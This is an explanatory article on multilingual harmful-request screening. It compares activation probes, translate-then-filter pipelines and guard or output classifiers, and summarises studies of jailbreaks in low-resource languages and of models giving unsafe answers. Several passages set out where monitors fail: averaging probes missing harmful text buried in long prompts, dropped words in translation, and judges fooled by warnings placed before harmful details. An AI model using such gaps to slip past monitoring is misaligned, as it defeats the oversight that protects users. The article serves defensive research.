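# Catching harmful requests in any language: internal monitors, translation pipelines and output classifiers compared

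## What are the ways to screen a request, and why does its language matter?

Request screening means checking what people ask an AI system, and often what it answers, so that its operator can stop harmful help before anyone receives it. Most of these systems are assistants built on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from large amounts of text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues consider present training methods too fragile to be the only safeguard (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Operators therefore add monitors, which flag requests or answers for blocking or review. People write to assistants in many languages, but most safety research has concentrated on English (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 2026).

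An operator who wants a monitor to work beyond English has three broad options. The first is an internal monitor, which examines the numbers the assistant's model computes while processing the request. The second is translate-then-filter, which translates the request into English and classifies the translation. The third is a separate classifier that works on the original text. This can be a guard model, which labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, or an output classifier, which examines what the assistant wrote.

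### The path of a request

The Swahili question "Je, unaweza kunisaidia kufungua akaunti ya benki?" means "Can you help me open a bank account?" and is harmless. Adding *bandia* ("fake") after *akaunti* turns it into a request for help with fraud. A monitor has to allow the first request and block the second, but they differ by only one word, which an English filter may not recognize.

The earliest check happens before the assistant's model receives the request. A guard model reads the Swahili sentence directly, so it needs to know Swahili well enough to recognize how much *bandia* ("fake") matters to the request. Translate-then-filter depends on the translator instead. An ordinary English filter can catch the request if the translation keeps "fake", but if the translator drops or softens the word, the filter receives an innocent question about banking.

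An internal monitor works at the next stage, while the model is processing the sentence. It needs no translation and no second language model.

Last comes the answer. An output classifier has evidence that the request alone may not supply, since a page of instructions for fraud is incriminating however innocently somebody asked for it. The price is delay, or else a check that runs piece by piece as the answer appears. Waiting for the answer does not escape the language problem either, because a Swahili question usually gets a Swahili answer. (For some languages it might. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, frequently failed or fell back on English when they addressed it in Fon, Bambara or Oromo.)

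In practice these stages overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of the defences around Anthropic's Claude models, uses "exchange classifiers", which judge the request and the answer together. One of them is an internal monitor on Claude Sonnet 4, so an internal monitor can keep working while the model writes.

### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Strings that were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary become single tokens, and rarer strings are split into several. English words therefore stay fairly whole, while words in many other languages are broken into smaller pieces. The Swahili word *bandia* ("fake"), for example, may become two or three tokens, none of which has that meaning. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide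 (2026) measured the difference on sentences with the same meaning in every language, dividing each language's tokens per word by the English figure. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, the median for the African languages in the main test set, including Swahili, was 1.88 times the English figure, and the worst case, Bambara in the N'Ko script, was 8.92 times. Any monitor that has to process the text afresh must also process these extra tokens.

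The model puts the fragments back together in its layers. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers, each of which recalculates a token's list using the tokens around it. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Engineers don't choose what the numbers represent, but after training they carry a lot of information about meaning, which a small classifier can learn to extract.

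That classifier is the probe. In its simplest form, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, it takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of a request's n tokens at one layer near the middle of the model and computes

score = σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe averages over the tokens, adds a constant b, and applies the function σ, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training uses labelled requests to adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until harmful requests score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

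Averaging dilutes the signal from a single harmful sentence in a very long prompt. When Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of code, their averaging probe missed 99% of them. Another probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. Google has since deployed probes of this family in Gemini.

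A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes to answer the request. If an activation holds 8,000 numbers, a linear probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a separate language model of comparable ability as a monitor on every request could double the cost.

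This saving is available only to those who can access the model's activations, a limit that Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) acknowledge for their own multilingual monitor in *OMNIGUARD*. Google can probe Gemini, and anyone can probe a model with downloadable weights. A company that rents access to a closed model sees only text, so it can use only translation and separate classifiers.

### Why ability travels further than caution

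The standard explanation for why models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Models are pretrained on a huge and varied body of text, but their later safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples, so they end up with abilities that safety training did not cover. On some inputs, a model can still follow instructions but fails to refuse harmful ones, which *Jailbroken* calls mismatched generalization. The paper offered this as a hypothesis and supported it by showing that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both models of 2023, would comply with encoded versions of requests that they refused in plain English. It listed other languages as another likely case.

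Swahili fits the description rather well. As for ability, Azime and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili texts by topic about as accurately as English ones, and that translation worked clearly better for Swahili than for the other African languages. They rate Swahili "fully ready" for inclusion in safety benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so these results probably understate what an assistant can do in Swahili today.

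*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were in English only. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. Swahili appeared in ten of them, more than French did, but four of the ten drew on the same pool of tweets under different labels. None of the ten had self-harm or sexual content that Swahili speakers had originally written in Swahili. Annotators also disagreed considerably about the labels, with agreement for Swahili ranging from 0.13 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

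Swahili has native data on political misinformation, collected because of a Kenyan election, while French has none, so scarcity is only part of the explanation. The fake bank account is a case of fraud, which is not among the six kinds of harm the audit tracked. The only Swahili resource in the audit that centres on fraud is a set of 156 tasks, most of them machine-translated, for testing AI agents.

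Language affects the assistant's monitors as well as the assistant. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), most guard models had no multilingual safety training, even when they were built on language models trained in many languages. PolyGuard's training set, one of the largest multilingual sets for guard models, has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, but Onuoha and colleagues note that it doesn't include Swahili.

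Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, or people will get past it by using abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. They called this principle safety-capability parity. It is the best argument for internal monitors, since a probe uses the model's own representation of a Swahili request. But the argument isn't conclusive, because the probe still has to learn from labels, and most labels are English. The approach therefore depends on a fraudulent request in Swahili producing activations close enough to those of its English equivalent for an English-trained probe to catch it. Translate-then-filter depends instead on the translator, and a guard model depends on its own training data.

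### What "low-resource" means

Researchers usually call languages such as Swahili low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training. They usually measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) calls a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium above 0.1%, low above 0.01%, and extremely low below that. In its figures, English had 45.9%, Italian 2.57% and Swahili 0.0077%, although Swahili has slightly more speakers than Italian. The proportions change slowly. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives English 43.4%, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba 0.0009% in a crawl from early 2025.

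The labels vary much more than the numbers. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) uses a single cutoff of 0.1%, which makes Korean a high-resource language, while Lai and colleagues class it as medium-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Bengali in the middle tier in one list and the low tier in another. Onuoha and colleagues put Swahili in the middle tier because they count usable datasets rather than web pages. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues used both labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages to place Swahili in class 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

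An average over "low-resource languages" may thus cover quite different sets of languages in two studies, so it helps to check which ones are included. Hardly any study includes languages from the bottom of the scale. In the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, this is Class 0, which contains the 2,191 languages with almost no digital text, or 88% of those they classified.

### How to score a monitor

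A monitor scores each request and flags those that score above a threshold the operator picks. The table shows ten requests, in English for convenience, with invented scores.

| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help me open a fake bank account | harmful | 0.94 | flagged | flagged |
| Help me forge my landlord's signature | harmful | 0.83 | flagged | flagged |
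| How do banks spot fake accounts? | harmless | 0.71 | flagged | flagged |
| Write a message to trick a stranger out of money | harmful | 0.64 | flagged | flagged |
| Someone forged my signature. What now? | harmless | 0.52 | passed | flagged |
| Help me get into my neighbour's email | harmful | 0.41 | passed | flagged |
| Help me open a bank account | harmless | 0.33 | passed | passed |
| How do I cancel a lost card? | harmless | 0.22 | passed | passed |
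| Give me a recipe for pilau | harmless | 0.08 | passed | passed |
| How do I greet my mother-in-law? | harmless | 0.05 | passed | passed |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. At a threshold of 0.6, the monitor flags three of the four harmful requests (75%) and one of the six harmless ones (17%). Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the detection rate to 100% but doubles the false positive rate to 33%. Accuracy, the share of all ten requests classified correctly, is 80% at both thresholds, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

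AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

All of the monitor's false alarms come from the questions about spotting fake accounts and about a forged signature. These are hard negatives, harmless requests whose wording resembles that of harmful ones. Without them, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, which would overstate how well the monitor works. Real tests show the same effect. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out requests for help with cyberattacks, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of hard negatives from computer security.

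If the same ten requests arrive in Swahili and every score comes out a quarter lower, their order does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But at the old threshold of 0.6, the monitor now catches only two of the four harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 restores the earlier result. Setting the threshold to suit the language and traffic is called calibration, and a study that reports only AUROC cannot show whether a monitor needs it.

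Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false positive rate matters a great deal. If a thousand out of a million requests were harmful, a monitor with the table's rates at 0.6 would catch 750 of them and wrongly flag about 166,500 others. This is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* calibrates its classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold with the same priority, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a hard negative less than either.

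The approaches can be compared on four criteria. Coverage is the range of languages and formats over which the detection rate holds up. Failure modes are the conditions under which that rate drops sharply, such as a mistranslated word or a script that the model handles poorly. False alarms are measured as the false positive rate in each language, separately for everyday requests and for hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This rate matters because a monitor could reach full coverage by flagging everything. Overhead is the computation and delay that a monitor adds to each request, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all of the traffic.

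## Are models still less safe outside English?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 79% when an attacker could try each request in several low-resource languages and count a success in any of them. Newer measurements disagree about how much of that gap remains, and some models are less safe in English than in other languages.

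The most detailed of these studies is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 models from five families on 315 mostly harmful requests, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and any that contained some actionable help counted as unsafe, even if it began with a refusal.

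| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers, all languages together | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 |

As the 2023 result would suggest, the GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English. That count overstates how widespread the reversal is, because a model tested at four settings is counted four times. When each model is counted at a single setting, six of the 16 did worst in English.

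Grok accounts for most of the gap between English and Bengali. Its configurations together answered 22.0% of the English requests unsafely, compared with 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Mismatched generalization, the idea that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training, does not predict this, since safety training should work best in English. Zhang and colleagues do not identify a mechanism, but they suggest that developers may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety.

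In a repeat of the test with a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, the same number as before. Eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had dropped out, so the reversal depends on the requests as well as on the model. Most of the models tested are small or fast ones, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their developers have since released much stronger systems.

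### Refusing, or failing to understand?

A model might look safe in Javanese only because it doesn't understand the harmful request. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had a second model separate Grok's genuine responses from those that showed incomprehension, such as requests for a translation or off-topic replies. Only about 2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed incomprehension. Without those answers, 16.1% of responses in Javanese and 12.5% in Bengali were unsafe, still well below the 22.3% in English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in low-resource languages.

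In low-resource languages, however, models were more likely to refuse a request on some of the ten repetitions and help on others. English answers were the most consistent. Inconsistency matters because a user can ask again. If a model gives an unsafe answer one time in ten, and the tries are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A test that tries each request once would record a failure rate of 10%.

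### Is it the model, the language or the request?

A single failure rate mixes up several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer is a correct one:

chance of a safe answer = σ( a × [ (m + d) − (p + l + g) ] )

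The first bracket is the model's caution. Its general level is m, and d adjusts this for the language, since a model may be more cautious in Korean than in English. The second bracket is the request's difficulty, which adds together its difficulty in English (p), the difficulty the language adds to every request (l), and any further difficulty specific to this request in this language (g). In English, d, l and g are all zero. The multiplier a measures how sharply the request separates cautious models from less cautious ones, and σ is the function from the probe formula. If a is 1 and caution exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. Increasing g by 1 lowers it to 73%.

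Exam boards need a term like g because a question about cricket is harder for students who have never watched a match than for equally able students who have. But l and g are hard to tell apart, because a language that is hard throughout looks much like one with many hard requests. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that behaved nearly alike in all ten languages as fixed points, and held the other gaps close to zero unless there was clear evidence otherwise. In simulations that imitated the real data, however, between 2.5% and 27% of the requests chosen as fixed points had gaps of their own, depending on how common such gaps were.

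The formula, fitted on nine languages, predicted which answers in the tenth would be safe with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.70 for each model's average failure rate alone. Much of what makes a request succeed therefore carries over between languages, but the rest is spread unevenly across them. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of the requests outside the fixed set were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

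Four automatic measures of translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali then rated 945 translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. Quality explained little overall because most translations were good enough, but the few bad ones produced some of the largest gaps. In Chinese, a question about drugging somebody's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. A Bengali version of a question about selling drugs to children used the word for medicine. A model that answers such a question is responding to something milder than the English original, so the test is at fault rather than the model.

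A single mistranslated request can greatly distort a result. Seven of the fifteen largest gaps come from a question about hot-wiring a car, which in Bengali asks how to warm the car up. Zhang and colleagues observe that large gaps cluster in theft and weapons, and suggest that physical concepts carry over between languages less well than abstract ones. Among the hundred largest gaps, theft averages 4.0 and discrimination 2.2, but by their figures theft falls to about 2.1 without the car question. Weapons, at 2.7, still supports the idea, though less strongly.

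Even a good translation can make a request less relevant or less threatening. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated requests with very large gaps either depended on foreign concepts, such as American social security numbers, or sounded less threatening in their culture.

### Languages with even less text

Swahili and Javanese have about the least text of the languages in that study, but most of the world's languages have far less. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages and found a much worse result. Depending on the model, 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests it had handled safely in English got an unsafe answer when translated.

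This measure cannot detect a reversal like Grok's, because it leaves out every request that went wrong in English. That exclusion alone would not produce such high figures, since a model that failed on a random 5% of requests in every language would score only 5%. Garbled translations are a more serious concern. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, but translation also tended to fail in those families, so their ranking may partly reflect translation errors. Differences between models in how they handled these families remained under every control. However, nine of the ten models changed places in the overall safety ranking when Migone calculated the same quantity in three different ways.

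*AfriGuard* (2026) tested models on requests in ten African languages and on English translations of the same requests. Models refused unsafe requests less often in most of the African languages than in English, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. Part of the difference came from the program that counted the refusals. A new program found more refusals in the African languages, possibly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. Text in these languages reaches a length limit sooner because it needs more tokens than the same text in English.

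Attack success in low-resource languages varies widely among models with downloadable weights. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports averages from 1.16% to 37.22% across seven such models, with Llama 3.1 8B at 18.49%. The models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages but still answered harmless ones, so the problem does not look like a general loss of ability.

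### What government institutes found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test run by national AI safety institutes and similar offices, led by Singapore's. The test covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two older open models, in ten languages. People who knew each language well checked the translations and judged the answers, which few other studies match.

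Safety was slightly worse outside English, in Japanese and Mandarin as well as Swahili. On average, every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of this difference may reflect weaker ability rather than weaker caution. But in tests with prompts designed to override the model's instructions, only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. English was weaker on privacy, with results 8% and 14% below those of the best other language.

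The institutes also compared their human judges with a language model doing the same job. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. In most of these disagreements, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the model rated it safe because of the warning. Automatic judges produced nearly all the other figures here, so small differences between languages deserve little weight. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge, the share of unsafe answers from GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

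### What the leading developers report

Developers publish results for newer models, but in less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on the company's consumer site. Anthropic switched off its real-time probes and other production safeguards for this test, so the remaining answers are the ones those safeguards would have to catch.

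The card combines the seven languages into one figure. If each language had an equal share of the requests, the highest possible failure rate for any one language on the consumer site would be 3.3%, and only if every failure were in that language. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives a maximum of 37%, so a large gap between languages is possible there, though unlikely. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, a third-party summary of its system card, mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages. All seven have far more text on the web than Swahili.

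Google DeepMind publishes changes in violation rates from one model to the next. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that violations fell by 3.9 percentage points on the general text test and 2.6 on the multilingual one, compared with Gemini 3 Flash. The next version improved mainly in other languages, with falls of 1.35 and 5.45 points reported in *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The small model improved mainly on the general test, with falls of 8.14 and 0.92 points reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Progress on one test evidently does not guarantee equal progress on the other. The 5.45-point fall also means that Gemini 3.5 Flash must have broken the rules in at least 5.45% of the multilingual tests.

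Meanwhile, models' answers in these languages have improved. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, capability scores for Claude models range from 97.4% to 99.5% in German, 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili and 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba. If one of these models answers a harmful request in Swahili, the answer is likely to be competent.

### How much a monitor has to catch

Suppose an operator wants no more than 1% of harmful requests to get an unsafe answer. If the model alone answers 5% of them unsafely, a monitor has to catch at least 80% of those answers. In general, the minimum share it must catch is 1 − (target rate ÷ the model's unsafe-answer rate).

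| Model and languages | Unsafe answers | Share a monitor must catch | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 on the consumer site, seven widely spoken languages | 0.5% | none | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, same languages | 5.3% | 81% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's chat model, ten languages | 3.0% | 67% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini, ten languages | 6.6% | 85% | Zhang and colleagues |
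| Grok's fast non-reasoning models, Bengali | 18.8% | 95% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Grok's fast non-reasoning models, English | 35.4% | 97% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, low-resource languages | 18.5% | 95% | *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* |
| Ten widely used models, 78 low-resource languages, after a safe answer in English | 21.9% to 44.4% | 95% to 98% | Migone |

The test sets differ, so the rows don't rank the models, but they do show where a monitor is most useful for each one. With a good system prompt, Claude leaves few failures for a monitor to catch in widely spoken languages. GPT models need a monitor most in languages like Swahili and Javanese. Grok models need one most in English, so an operator who monitored only non-English traffic would miss the worst of the problem. In the lowest-resource languages, almost any model may need a monitor that catches 19 out of 20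 failures.

The monitor has to catch the harmful requests that the model itself failed to refuse, which is harder than detecting 95% of harmful requests in general. A separate classifier trained mostly on English may miss the same requests. An internal monitor can catch them only if the model's activations still mark a request as harmful when the model answers it.

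## How does a monitor that reads shared representations work?

This type of monitor relies on a model producing similar activations for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. Verma and colleagues built one, OMNIGUARD, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They found the layer where translations have the most similar activations, then trained a small classifier on the activations from that layer.

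### Finding a layer that languages share

The search needs a way to compare two activations. Verma and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (|x| × |y|)

The product x·y is calculated as in the probe formula, and |x|, the length of a list, is the square root of x·x. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

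A high cosine between translations proves little by itself, because some layers give fairly similar activations to almost any two sentences. The U-Score, short for universality score, corrects for this by subtracting the similarity of sentences that are not translations of each other. For N English sentences e₁ to eₙ and their translations l₁ to lₙ into one other language, it is

U-Score = [average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) over the N translation pairs] − [average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) over the N(N−1) pairs where i and j differ]

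Here is an example with two sentences and invented similarities.

| | Nisaidie kufungua akaunti ya benki | Soko liko wapi? |
|---|---|---|
| Help me open a bank account | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Where is the market? | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The translations average (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the mismatched pairs average (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45, so the U-Score is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. If the mismatched pairs had scored 0.85 and 0.75 instead, the U-Score would have been 0.05, even though the translations were just as similar.

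Verma and colleagues calculated the score at every layer of Llama, using sentences from Flores200, a public collection of the same sentences in many languages. They tested 53 natural languages, including English, and 20 cipher languages. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for the natural languages and was much lower for the ciphers.

The calculation doesn't require examples of harmful requests, so an operator can run it in any language that has translated text. But it doesn't test whether the chosen layer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The two Swahili banking requests differ only in the word *bandia* ("fake"), while the mismatched pairs in the U-Score usually differ in topic. A layer could separate banking from markets in every language and still place the two banking requests very close together.

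### Training OMNIGUARD's classifier

Verma and colleagues randomly selected 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half harmless, from the Aegis AI Content Safety dataset, a collection of texts with safety labels. They translated these into the other 52 natural languages with Google Translate and into the cipher languages with fixed rules. They then trained the classifier on 37 of the 73 languages and kept the other 36 for testing. The training set contained 103,600 texts, all versions of the same 2,800 examples. PolyGuard's training set has about 18 times as many texts.

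Swahili was one of the 37 training languages, so OMNIGUARD does not depend entirely on English examples to recognize harm in Swahili. In effect, it needs translation only during training, whereas translate-then-filter translates every request. Translation errors can still produce mislabeled training examples. If the translator had dropped *bandia* from one, the classifier would have learned from an innocent banking question labeled "harmful".

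OMNIGUARD averages the layer 57 activations over all the tokens in a text, so a Swahili sentence that splits into more tokens than its English equivalent still produces a list of numbers of the same length. But OMNIGUARD may share the weakness of the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, which missed short harmful passages in long prompts.

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, so the boundary between harmful and harmless activations can be curved.

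A curved boundary is flexible, but it makes success harder to interpret. The classifier could learn one rule for Spanish and Italian and another for Tamil and Telugu, and so do well in all four even if Llama represented harm differently in each pair. Good results in languages that the classifier wasn't trained on are better evidence that Llama's representation of harm is shared.

### Simpler probes

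A linear probe has a straight boundary, which it sets by projecting every activation onto a single direction. The simplest way to find that direction is the difference of means, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score = θ·x

For requests, μ⁺ is the average activation of the harmful training examples and μ⁻ is that of the harmless ones, so their difference, θ, is the harmfulness direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages scores 5.5, which is a natural threshold. A request with activation (3, 1) scores 7, so the probe flags it, while a request with activation (1, 2) scores 4 and passes.

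If the examples span several languages and each language contributes the same harmful and harmless requests, anything peculiar to Swahili text affects both averages equally and cancels out in the subtraction. But if most of the harmful examples were in Swahili and most of the harmless ones in English, θ would point partly from English towards Swahili, and the probe would tend to flag people for writing in Swahili.

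Logistic regression computes p = σ(w·x + b), the estimated probability that a request is harmful, from an activation x that already combines the tokens. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful request adds a penalty of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes influence training most. Training usually also penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data.

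*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out the main difference between the two methods. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression takes every example into account and can find a better boundary when the centres are a poor guide. Linear discriminant analysis is a compromise between them. It starts from the difference of means but gives less weight to features that vary a lot among requests of the same kind:

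w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where S is a table of how much the numbers in the activations vary, alone and together, within each group.

Logistic regression is not always better than the simpler difference of means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two on medical questions and found similar AUROCs in most writing styles. In one style, the difference of means scored 0.07 higher on average across four models.

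The difference of means may also give more repeatable directions than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the training topics into halves and compared the directions from each half. For one model's last-token activations, agreement between the halves was 0.86 in English and 0.71 in Hausa with the difference of means, compared with 0.52 and 0.30 with logistic regression. In Yoruba, neither method gave a repeatable direction: agreement was 0.11 with the difference of means and −0.02 with logistic regression. These comparisons used a fixed layer and a fixed penalty on the weights, so a better-tuned logistic probe might narrow the gap.

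One probe can work with two directions that don't match exactly. If the harmfulness direction turns by an angle and nothing else changes, a fixed difference-of-means probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of that angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar tolerance when he trained logistic probes on four models and applied them unchanged to newer models derived from them. The harmfulness direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. He compared models rather than languages, but the same geometry would apply if the direction in Swahili differed somewhat from the one in English.

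### Which layer, and how many?

To find out how much the choice of layer matters, Verma and colleagues also trained their classifier on layer 10, layer 75 and the last layer. They tested these three versions and the original, which uses layer 57, on four collections of toxic and harmless text. The average accuracy was 73.4% for layer 57, 67.0% for layer 75, 64.1% for layer 10 and 58.1% for the last layer. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores. The paper's own averages for the three alternatives are slightly higher.) Layer 57 scored highest on every collection. But they tested no layer between 10 and 57, so the experiment doesn't show that the U-Score finds the best layer.

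In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) chose the layer for their probe by how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each layer, they computed a direction by linear discriminant analysis and measured its AUROC on 100 labelled validation requests. They then trained an ordinary linear probe on the layer with the highest AUROC. Their multilingual test covered eight small models and 16 languages other than English, with 200 training requests in each language.

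They reported F1 scores. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the earlier example of ten requests, the monitor with a threshold of 0.6 flagged four requests, of which three were harmful. Its precision and detection rate were both 75%, so its F1 was 0.75. If half of all requests are harmful, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

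With logistic regression on Llama 3.2 3B, the largest of the eight models, F1 ranged from 0.750 in Arabic to 0.835 in German and averaged 0.798. The 1B version of the same model averaged 0.745 and did worse in all 16 languages, which suggests that probes benefit from a more capable model. The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain the differences between languages. Russian scored 0.761, below Czech at 0.801 and Dutch at 0.814, although the web contains much more Russian than either.

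These results show that a probe can detect harm within each language, but not that the languages share a representation of it, because Ermellino and colleagues chose a new layer and trained a new probe for every language. The harmfulness directions in German and Arabic could be at right angles, and both probes would still work. A test for a shared representation has to apply a probe trained on one language to another without retraining it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) does this by training a probe on English alone and scoring it in nine other languages.

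Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction they found plays a causal role in how a model represents safety, because subtracting it from an activation changes the probe's output from unsafe to safe. But subtracting α units of the probe's own direction always lowers w·x by α × |w|, whether or not the model uses that direction. A more convincing test would check whether the subtraction changes the model's answers.

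Another approach is to combine layers. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, present a monitor named SIREN, which they build in the following steps:

1. Average the activations over the tokens at every layer and train a linear probe there, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Rank the features by the size of their weights, and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total weight.
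3. Multiply each layer's remaining features by (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 of that layer's probe. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0.
4. Join the results into one long list and train a small neural network on it.

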